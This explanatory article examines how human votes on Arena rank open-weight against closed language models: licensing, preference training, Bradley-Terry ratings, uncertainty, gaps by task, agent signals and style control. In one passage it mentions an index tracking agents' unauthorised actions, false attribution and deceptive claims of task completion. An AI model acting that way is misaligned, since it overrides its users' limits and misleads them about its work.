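# Open-weight and closed language models in human judgement, and what the gap between them says about preference alignment

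## What is compared, and how votes become ratings

Anyone can download an open-weight language model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through a product such as a chat app or through a programming interface (API). People use both kinds to answer questions, write code and draft documents. When they compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, they choose the closed model's answer somewhat more often. One explanation is that developers of closed models do more, or better, training on human preferences. But a vote also depends on how much the model knows, how it lays out the answer and who is voting.

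### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight releases fall short of open-source AI as defined by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software. Its definition requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms usable, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to a developer who wants to call only the weights open source. Some of the data may stay private. For example, the law often forbids sharing medical records, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* accepts a detailed description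 in such cases so that open-source AI can exist in medicine.

Few prominent models meet the definition. When volunteers tested it, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2 met it, but Llama 2 from Meta and Mixtral from Mistral did not, although anyone could download their weights. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the definition requires.

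Researchers can run an open-weight model, retrain it and return to exactly the same version years later, which closed models rarely allow. But they usually cannot see the preference data behind either kind of model, so they cannot examine the training that might explain the gap. The open-weight label applies to individual releases rather than whole companies. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss alongside its closed GPT line.

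### From text predictor to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. All the stages after pretraining are called post-training.

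Post-training usually starts with example answers. People or other models write good replies to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. This teaches the model the form of an assistant's reply, but little about which of two plausible answers is better.

Preference training supplies that. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a judge, human or otherwise, marks the better of the two. In the classical method the developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y), such that

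P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

A lead of one point in score thus corresponds to a 73% chance of preference. Next comes reinforcement learning: the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

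where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer *y*, π₀ is the same probability before this stage began, and β sets how heavily to penalise drift from the starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people judged. Without it, training tends to find peculiar texts that score well and that nobody would choose.

Direct preference optimisation is the best-known version of a shorter method. For the assistant that maximises the expression above, the reward of an answer equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. The developer can therefore replace r in the first formula with β · log(π/π₀) and train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.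 In effect, training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

In practice, laboratories mix and repeat these stages. Many also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass its tests. This kind of post-training involves no judgement about which answer people prefer, and it mainly improves capability.

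The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which also turns public votes into leaderboards. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaderboards and reward models both use it, but that a leaderboard gives each model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores a single answer given its prompt.

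### What "preference alignment" means

Preference alignment is how well a model's answers match what people choose. Preference training is only one way to achieve it. A model can also win votes by answering correctly when its rival does not.

The phrase "preference alignment" does not directly refer to safety, honesty or correctness. A voter who does not check the date may prefer a fluent answer that gets it wrong to a clumsy one that gets it right, and a model that declines a dangerous request will probably disappoint the person who made it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use "alignment" in the preference sense when they complain in *Chatbot Arena* that benchmarks fail to capture it. Their paper introduced the public voting platform now called Arena, which has since given the word a second use. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, an "Alignment Index" went live in October 2026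 that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion in sessions where models work as agents. A model could do well on that index and poorly with voters, or the reverse.

### Tasks that people judge

Blind pairwise votes supply by far the most data. A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees two answers side by side from unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for one answer, calls a tie or declares both bad. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names the user already knows do not count towards the rankings. By 22 November 2026, the chat ranking, the Text Arena, was based on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models (Arena, 2026). People bring their own questions, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed list. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over marks out of ten because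 a crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The drawback is that nobody checks whether the preferred answer was right.

Expert comparison of finished work is slower. A specialist receives a brief from their own profession and two completed pieces of work, perhaps legal memos or spreadsheets, and says which is better. In OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test, professionals compare a model's output with a fellow professional's without knowing which is which. Such judges can catch errors that a casual voter would miss, but their time is expensive and the number of judgements stays small. Arena's "Expert" ranking uses the 5.5% of user prompts that demand the most specialised reasoning, but the judge is still whoever typed the prompt, expert or not.

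Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models on signals from long sessions in which they carry out tasks, such as whether the user downloads the file, expresses disapproval or asks for a retry. This removes the artificial step of voting but adds another, because someone has to decide what each reaction means. The early "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge. The ranking's command-line reliability signal is not a human reaction, since a language model decides which failures were the agent's fault.

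Language models are commonly used as judges well beyond Arena. They are cheap and fast, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes them as a way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to collect. Strong models agree with human judges about as often as humans agree with one another, as Bakshi and colleagues note from earlier work, but they favor answers in particular positions and of particular lengths. Adding more comparisons does not average out such biases, which are tolerable when one model is far better than another but much less so when the gap is a few percentage points. The only evidence that a judge model tracks human preference is its agreement with human votes on an earlier set of models, and new models may have tendencies that this check never covered. A judge model's verdicts can therefore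 substitute for human votes where those are missing, but they cannot overrule them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena gives each model *i* a rating R_i and supposes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Reward models use the same formula, except for the base and the 400, which come from chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning. The gaps between leading models are far smaller. The curve is nearly straight in that range, so each 10 points adds about 1.4 percentage points to the expected share of wins.

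| Rating gap | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In an invented example, models A and B are compared in 1,000 decisive votes, and A wins 556. The odds in A's favour are 556 to 444, or about 1.25 to 1. Solving the formula for the rating gap gives 400 × log₁₀(556/444), or about 39 points. If B is rated 1,400, A is rated about 1,439.

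The ratings of hundreds of models have to fit all the votes at once. For any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability to each vote that people cast, and fitting finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most probable. Under those ratings, each model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it met, equals its actual number, which is why a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Arena does not draw all pairs equally often, so the fit weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn. The code is public, and LMArena, as the company was then called, has released some of the votes, so anyone can rerun the calculation on part of the data.

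At its launch in 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates two ratings after every game and so gives recent games more influence. This suits chess, where players improve or decline. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained that it changed to Bradley-Terry because most models are fixed, so the order of the votes should not matter. It also acknowledged that closed models may change without notice. When LMSYS separated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had pooled under one name, their ratings differed by 49 points. It has since tried to list dated versions separately, but the assumption that a model is fixed is still safer for downloaded weights than for a hosted service.

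LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which shrinks the gaps between ratings. If A and B also tied 500 times, A's score would become 806 out of 1,500 and the gap would fall from 39 points to 26, even though the decisive votes stayed the same. Ties are common. In the 2023 and 2024 votes that Bakshi and colleagues examined, 35% of those between unrelated models were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has reopened the question of whether a tie signals equal quality. This is doubtful, because two correct answers to an easy question will tie whichever models wrote them.

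The fit can also account for influences on votes other than the models themselves. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into blind comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to keep these effects out of the models' ratings. Style control adjusts for length and formatting in the same way.

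### What the confidence interval covers

Another thousand votes would have given a different result. For the invented pair, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to about 61 points, so A is very probably ahead, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take some 19,000 decisive votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the ranking, so a new model's exact rank is not very reliable. For this reason, Arena publishes a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank a model could have. The best rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, and the worst is the total number of models minus those whose intervals lie wholly below. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap.

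*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, from older Arena data put a different model in first place. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker open-weight model, and such upsets affect a fitted rating more than expected results do. The new leader was another version of GPT-4. This is a reason to doubt a first place held by a very small margin, but it provides little evidence about gaps of 50 or 100 points.

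The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the sample of votes, not for changes in who votes or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues calculate it in a way that stays valid even where the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but the interval then surrounds the best-fitting score, which may still mispredict results for particular pairs of models. If voters reward a habit that has no value, collecting more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

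### Only differences mean anything

Adding 100 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula contains only the difference R_j − R_i. The votes therefore don't determine the level of the scale, and someone has to choose it. Arena multiplies its raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". A rating of 1,500 is therefore not an absolute measure of quality, and the difference between a model's rating on a coding leaderboard and its rating in the Text Arena is meaningless.

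A rating also doesn't measure whether either answer was any good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes between models that never changed, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had become harder to satisfy but still ranked the same two models the same way. Relative verdicts are therefore the more stable measure, which helps when comparing open-weight and closed models, but a narrowing gap doesn't show whether users are happier with either side.

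### One scale for every voter and every prompt

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single rating, so if A leads B by 39 points and B leads C by 39, A must lead C by 78 and win about 61% of their votes. Bakshi and colleagues checked such chains in 1.8 million Arena votes and found that they fail for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the ratings predicted, and between models from the same laboratory they were 1.12 times. For unrelated models, the predictions were almost exactly right on average. Most comparisons between an open-weight and a closed model are of unrelated models, so this flaw has little effect on them, except where one company makes both.

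Disagreement among voters is harder to dismiss. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two electorates choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, opinions are scattered, but everyone's favorite is *a*, *b* or *c*, and everyone ranks *f* fourth. Both electorates produce identical pairwise results, so Bradley-Terry returns the same ranking for both, with *f* last, even though *f* is the favorite of 40% of the first electorate.

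A rating gap between two models doesn't show how preferences are spread across voters. If a closed model wins 60% of the votes against an open-weight one, it leads by about 70 points. Every voter might prefer the closed model on six prompts out of ten, or six voters in ten might always prefer it and the rest never do. In the second case, "people prefer closed models" would be a poor description of what people prefer.

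Real votes do split somewhat, most visibly by language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. The global ranking gave the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only 10.3% of votes, and rankings fitted to one language or language family did considerably better. Grok 4, in the global top five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. They somewhat overstate their case. They put the higher-rated model's chance of winning at 0.53 for a 50-point gap, but the scale they define gives 0.57, and weak predictions are to be expected when a platform deliberately pairs models of similar strength. Some of their groups contain little more than 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models, and they score the rankings on the same votes they fitted them to. Still, grouping votes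 by language separated the models much more sharply than grouping them at random, so the differences are probably not all noise. English accounted for 77% of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024. To the extent that this still holds, a global rating mostly reflects the preferences of people who write to models in English.

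## How large the gap is on different tasks

In Arena's rankings for 23 to 29 November 2026, the highest-rated closed model in chat led the best open-weight one by 39 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of the votes between them. In web development, where two models each build a page or app from the same request, the lead was 139 points, or 69%. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

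| Task | Highest-rated closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Closed model's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Text Arena) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 ± 10 | Kimi K3, 1,488 ± 4 | 39 ± 11 points | 56% (54–57%) |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,822 ± 15 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,683 ± 9 | 139 ± 17 points | 69% (67–71%) |
| Agent work (net improvement) | Claude Fable 5.2, +27.4% ± 3.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, +3.9% | 23.5 percentage points | no equivalent |

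Random variation in the votes can't explain either rating gap, though the intervals for the gaps are approximate because they treat the errors in the two ratings as unrelated. A week earlier, IT之家 reported the same 39-point gap in chat and a 141-point gap in web development. Ratings for new entries are less settled, and Claude Fable 5.2 lost 14 points in web development in the week to 22 November. Arena often lists one model several times, at different settings for how much it reasons before answering, and the table uses the highest-rated entry.

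A 56% share for the top-ranked chat model means that Kimi K3 would win about four in nine comparisons against it. Kimi K3 also matches or beats many other closed models. In the table that Arena published on 18 November, nineteen entries ranked above Kimi K3 in chat, all from Google, Meta or Anthropic. OpenAI's highest entry scored 1,485, two points below Kimi K3, and SpaceXAI's scored 1,475. The lead of closed models extends to more companies in web development, where OpenAI's best model was 81 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

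The gap can be wider inside one company than between companies. Google's best open-weight model scored 1,452 in the same table, 74 points behind its best closed model, and OpenAI's scored 1,352, 133 points behind. Both companies know how to train models that voters like, but their open-weight models are smaller or older than the ones they sell, so these gaps probably reflect release decisions more than skill.

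### Which models count as open-weight

Several of the highest-rated Chinese models have unusual or unclear licences, so naming the best open-weight one takes some care. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, counts as open-weight because Moonshot released its 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence requires businesses that offer models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their group's revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months. Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" and avoids "open source", which Willison counts in its favour.

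It is slightly less certain that Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights. The main evidence is that Arena lists it under its own licence rather than as "Proprietary", the label it gives closed models. If its weights were not public, the best web development model with a clearly open licence would be DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,659. The gap would then be 163 points, which corresponds to the leading closed model winning 72% of votes.

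Sources disagree about whether Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max is open-weight. The newsletter The Batch, in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, ranks it second among open-weight models, but Arena labels it proprietary. The disagreement doesn't affect the table, because Qwen 3.8 Max trails a Kimi model in both chat and web development.

Qwen4 Max has the highest web development rating of any Chinese model, at 1,752, but IT之家 lists no licences. Arena (2026) labelled the earlier Qwen3.7 Max proprietary in June, so it seems safer to treat Qwen4 Max as closed. If Alibaba has published its weights, or does so later, the gap in web development falls by half to 70 points, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 60% of votes. Tencent's Hy4 also has no confirmed licence, but it is ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in agent work.

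Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, both available under the permissive MIT licence, scored 1,482 and 1,480 for chat on 18 November. Both were within a few points of Kimi K3, so the choice among the three hardly affects chat results.

### How the gap has moved

The gap has widened and narrowed several times, largely in step with releases.

| Date | Task | Leading closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Closed model's expected share |
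|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Chat | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Chat | – | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | Chat | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Chat | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |
| Late July 2026 | Chat | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 23 | 53% |
| Late November 2026 | Chat | Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3 | 39 | 56% |
| 9 January 2026 | Web | an Anthropic model | a Z.ai model | 67 | 60% |
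| 12 February 2026 | Web | an Anthropic model | a Z.ai model | 118 | 66% |
| 19 June 2026 | Web | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | 61 | 59% |
| Mid-July 2026 | Web | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 ahead | below 50% |
| Late November 2026 | Web | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 139 | 69% |

The chat figures up to March 2026 come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Open-weight models were far behind in 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B brought them almost level by August 2024, but OpenAI's closed o1-preview then widened the gap again. The two sides were nearly level a second time in February 2025. Stanford HAI presents that month's 5-point gap as one between the United States and China, but the Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, was also open-weight. The sources disagree about when the gap next widened. Stanford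 HAI puts it in 2025, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tunguz, an investor who charted the Arena ratings in July 2026, has the two sides level for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the change to models from the start of 2026.

Ratings from different months are comparable only if the scale is stable, and the chat scale seems to have been stable over 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 in February and still is, and GLM-5 went from 1,455 to 1,457. Between Arena's table of 26 February and late November, the best closed rating rose by 24 points and the best open-weight rating rose by 33. The measured gap shrank from 48 points to 39, but each of those figures is uncertain by about 11 points, so the real gap may not have shrunk at all. The July figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from 0dev's *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI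 rankings*, a machine-written summary.

The gap in web development has been much less stable. The January figure is from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026). Two new Anthropic models had nearly doubled the gap five weeks later, in the 12 February ranking from Arena (2026). By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reversed most of that increase. Only Claude Fable 5 then ranked above it on Arena's list of the best performers for their cost, and Claude Fable 5 cost eleven times as much.

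Kimi K3 then took first place in Arena's front-end test, passing both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead in AI. That was on 18 July, when the model was still available only from its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot had promised to release the weights, but nobody else could download them until nine days after an open-weight model first led the ranking.

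The lead didn't last. Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the web ranking on 27 July, the same day Moonshot released the weights, and new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed through the autumn. By late November Kimi K3 was 23rd, 164 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The web gap on a single date can therefore mislead, because it depends on which side released a model last. Apart from that lead, though, open-weight models were behind on every date in the table.

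### What a 3.3% lead means

Stanford HAI also expresses the gap as a percentage, which is quoted more widely than the difference in points. According to its report's summary, the top closed model led the top open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The March 2026 ratings were 1,503 and 1,454, a difference of 49 points. That is 3.3% of the higher rating and 3.4% of the lower one, and the body of the report uses 3.4%. A 49-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of head-to-head votes.

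The 3.3% figure depends on the level of Arena's scale, which is arbitrary. Adding another 1,000 to every rating would turn 3.3% into 2%, and removing the 1,000 that Arena already adds would turn it into roughly 10%. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the closed model is or how much more often people choose it.

Ranks are also a misleading measure of the gap. In Arena data from March, GLM-5 was 103 points behind the leader in code and 47 behind in text, but it ranked eighth in code and only 21st in text because fewer models scored between it and the leader in code. CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026), which republished the data, concluded that code is "where open-weight shines". In November, the best open-weight model also ranked higher in web development (17th) than in chat (22nd), although the gap in web development was more than three times as large.

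In its summary, Stanford HAI counts six of the ten highest-rated models as closed, which implies that the other four were open-weight. But the first fifteen entries in Arena's table of 26 February were all proprietary. Stanford HAI may have counted only one model per company.

### Agent Arena

People don't vote between two answers in agent work, so the third row of the first table has to be read differently. In Arena's Agent Mode, people give whole jobs to a model that can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week around the launch of the ranking in June 2026. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research and planning at just under 11% each. Sessions averaged 16.5 tool calls.

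Arena picks the model for each session at random. This makes the ranking an experiment: users who got Claude Fable 5.2 should differ from those who got Kimi K3.1 Pro only by chance, so differences in how the sessions went are due to the model. Arena began with five signals:

- whether the user finally pressed the approve or the disapprove button for a task
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
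- whether the user accepted the model's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the model recovered from a failed command
- whether it called tools that don't exist

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average over all K models, each counted equally:

net improvement of model j = E[Y | j] − (1/K) · Σₖ E[Y | k],

where Y is the outcome of a session on that signal and E[Y | j] is its average when model *j* does the work. The headline score is the mean of the five results, with more weight on recent sessions.

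A score of zero means "as good as the average model in the ranking", and that average changes as models are added. Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks. Their scores are +10, 0 and −10. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 70% raises the average from 50% to 55%, so the first three scores drop to +5, −5 and −15, even though those models haven't changed and the differences between them are the same. Something like this probably happened to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose score in Arena's figures fell from +3.74% on 20 October to +1.05% a month later.

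The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model apparently grew from about 7 percentage points at the launch to more than 23 in November. At the launch, Arena put GPT-5.5 at 10.7%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 at 3.4% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 just below zero. By 13 August, Claude Opus 5 led the Arena (2026) ranking with 12.19%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 27.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 3.9%.

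Much of that growth may come from changes in the scoring. Arena changed two of the five signals in the autumn, so June and November scores partly measure different things. Both changes helped models that make few mistakes. Since 30 September, getting things right the first time has also raised a model's steerability score. According to Arena, the old score did not capture this advantage of the newest frontier models. Until 12 October, the command-line signal measured how many turns a model took to recover from an error. This left out every session without an error, and any later command that worked counted as a recovery, even an unrelated one. The signal now counts failures per command.

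Comparisons within the period after 12 October are safer. Between 20 October and late November, the gap between the same two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, grew slightly, from 16.6 to 18.1 percentage points. The gap at the top grew mainly because Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Claude Fable 5.2's lead depends heavily on one signal, praise against complaints, where it scored 68.7% (±12 points). It scored only 22.9% on confirmed success and 24.2% on steerability. If the five signals still count equally, praise accounts for half of its headline score. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows the same pattern. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of the next model on the overall index but slightly behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion. Users seem to like working with it more than its task completion rate would suggest, so part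 of the agent gap may not be about capability.

Another revision of the method on 18 November introduced a new family of agent rankings, including the Coding Index, so the old series probably ends there. IT之家's agent figures for the last two weeks of November are identical to the second decimal, which suggests that Arena had stopped updating them. The new index does not continue the old percentages, and Arena's description gives no basis for converting the index's points into shares of votes.

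The index also allows a comparison by cost, and the gap is much smaller between models that cost about the same. The median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $33.11 and took an hour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model under the MIT licence, scored 360 points lower at $0.20 a task. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, run at a medium setting for $0.22, was only 63 points ahead of DeepSeek. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, also under the MIT licence, came within 22 points of GPT-6 Luna at a slightly lower price. Most of the gap to the top of the coding ranking is therefore between expensive and cheap models, and few developers of open-weight models offer expensive ones.

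### Small in chat, larger in building

The gap is small in chat and larger when models build things or work as agents. The pattern also holds when open-weight models are compared with the tenth-placed entry instead of the best closed model. In chat, Kimi K3 trails the tenth-placed entry by 13 points, which means that entry would be expected to win 52% of votes between the two. In web development, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by 62 points, which corresponds to 59%. In March, CodeSOTA's copy of the Arena data already showed open-weight models 47 points behind in text and 44 behind on questions about images, but 103 behind in code. They were 231 points behind in web search, but that figure mostly reflects which models had entered, because the best open-weight entry was a small model from the company Diffbot.

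Most of the difference between the 39-point open-weight gap in chat and the 139-point gap in web development comes from voters telling all models apart more sharply in web development, including closed ones from each other. First and tenth place are 77 points apart there and 26 points apart in chat. The open-weight gap is about 1.8 times that distance in web development and 1.5 times in chat, so open-weight models do somewhat worse in web development even on this relative measure. The sharper voting is plausible because a broken button on a web page is easy to see, while two competent answers to an everyday question may be hard to choose between.

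Chat votes may no longer reflect some kinds of progress. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in the ranking in February, has 1,503 points in chat, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,502. If voters can't separate two Anthropic models that are nine months apart, the small gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 is weak evidence that those two are nearly equal in capability. It is still good evidence about what people choose in ordinary conversation, where someone who switched from the best closed model to Kimi K3 would prefer the new answers almost as often as the old ones. In web development, someone who switched from the best closed model to Kimi K3.1 Pro would prefer the old model's work more than two times in three.

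## Formatting, length and tone in human votes

Voters in the Text Arena see the layout of two answers before reading them. If closed models write longer answers, or organise them better with headings and lists, presentation might explain part of their 39-point lead in chat. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings.

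### How style control works

For every vote, LMSYS counts four things in each answer: tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), headings, bold passages and lists. The last three are elements of Markdown, a simple markup that chat apps display as formatted text. For each feature *f*, LMSYS takes the difference between answers A and B and divides it by their sum:

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

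This makes the difference proportional. On this measure, a 20-token gap is a difference of about 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales the four features so that their effects are comparable. If it does this in the usual way, one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference.

The rescaled differences, written *z*, join the ratings in the Bradley-Terry fit:

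log-odds that A beats B = (R_A − R_B)/174 + γ₁·z_length + γ₂·z_lists + γ₃·z_headings + γ₄·z_bold.

Dividing by 174 only converts Arena points into natural log-odds. The fit estimates the ratings and the four coefficients γ together, and the adjusted ranking uses the ratings without the style terms. An adjusted gap between two models predicts how often people would choose each one if their answers had the same length and formatting.

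| What the fit includes | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect on votes. Between two equally rated models, an answer that is one unit longer wins about 56% of the time, as if its model led by 43 rating points. One more unit of lists is worth about 5 points, headings 4 and bold text 3. Without length in the fit, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the fit attributes some of length's effect to lists.

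These tastes seem to have lasted beyond 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style coefficients in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second platform, where verified users of a chat app occasionally compare the model they are talking to with another. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures also reflect which models write at length. But when Scale AI adjusted the ratings for length, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

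### Two models that swap places

In the invented example from earlier, model A won 556 of 1,000 decisive votes against model B, which gave it log-odds of 0.225 and a lead of 39 points. Suppose that A's answers are one unit longer than B's and formatted the same way. Length alone would then give A log-odds of 0.249. Subtracting this from 0.225 leaves −0.024, which puts B ahead by 4 points after the adjustment. The votes are unchanged, but A's original lead is now attributed to the length of its answers.

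Style control similarly reversed the order of two real models in August 2024. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, was joint sixth in the unadjusted ranking, and Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus was joint sixteenth. With style control, Claude 3 Opus rose to tenth and Grok-2-mini dropped to eighteenth. Adjusting for length alone or formatting alone lowered Grok-2-mini to fifteenth. Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from adjusting for formatting, which on its own raised it to eighth, so its plain layout had apparently lost it votes. Their order also reversed on the harder prompts, where Grok-2-mini went from fifth to thirteenth and Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh.

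### From option to default

Style control began as an alternative view of the ranking. In April 2025 the platform's researchers still used "overall" to mean the unadjusted version. By 26 August the adjusted version must have become the default, because Arena announced that day that its search ranking would go back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry". It had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

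The chat ranking for late 2026 still seems to include style control. On 22 November, Arena ranked Claude 3 Opus 268th and Grok-2-mini 287th. Style control put them in the same order in 2024, when the raw ranking had Grok-2-mini ahead. The 39-point chat gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 therefore almost certainly excludes the estimated effect of length and formatting.

The 139-point gap in web development includes the full effect of appearance, whereas Arena removes part of that effect in chat. In Arena's public dataset of past rankings, only the text, vision, search and document rankings have a version with style control. Counting headings and bold text would make little sense for a web page, because its appearance is part of what the user asked for. This may explain some of the difference between the web development and chat gaps, but the rankings don't show how much.

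### Emoji and warmth

People may also respond to an answer's tone, which is harder to measure than its length or Markdown. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and five grades of tone, from very negative to very positive, to the fit in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, grade the tone of each answer and told it to ignore what the user had written. One answer it graded very positive called a trivia question about James Dean's dog "delightful" and ended by wishing the user happy fact-hunting.

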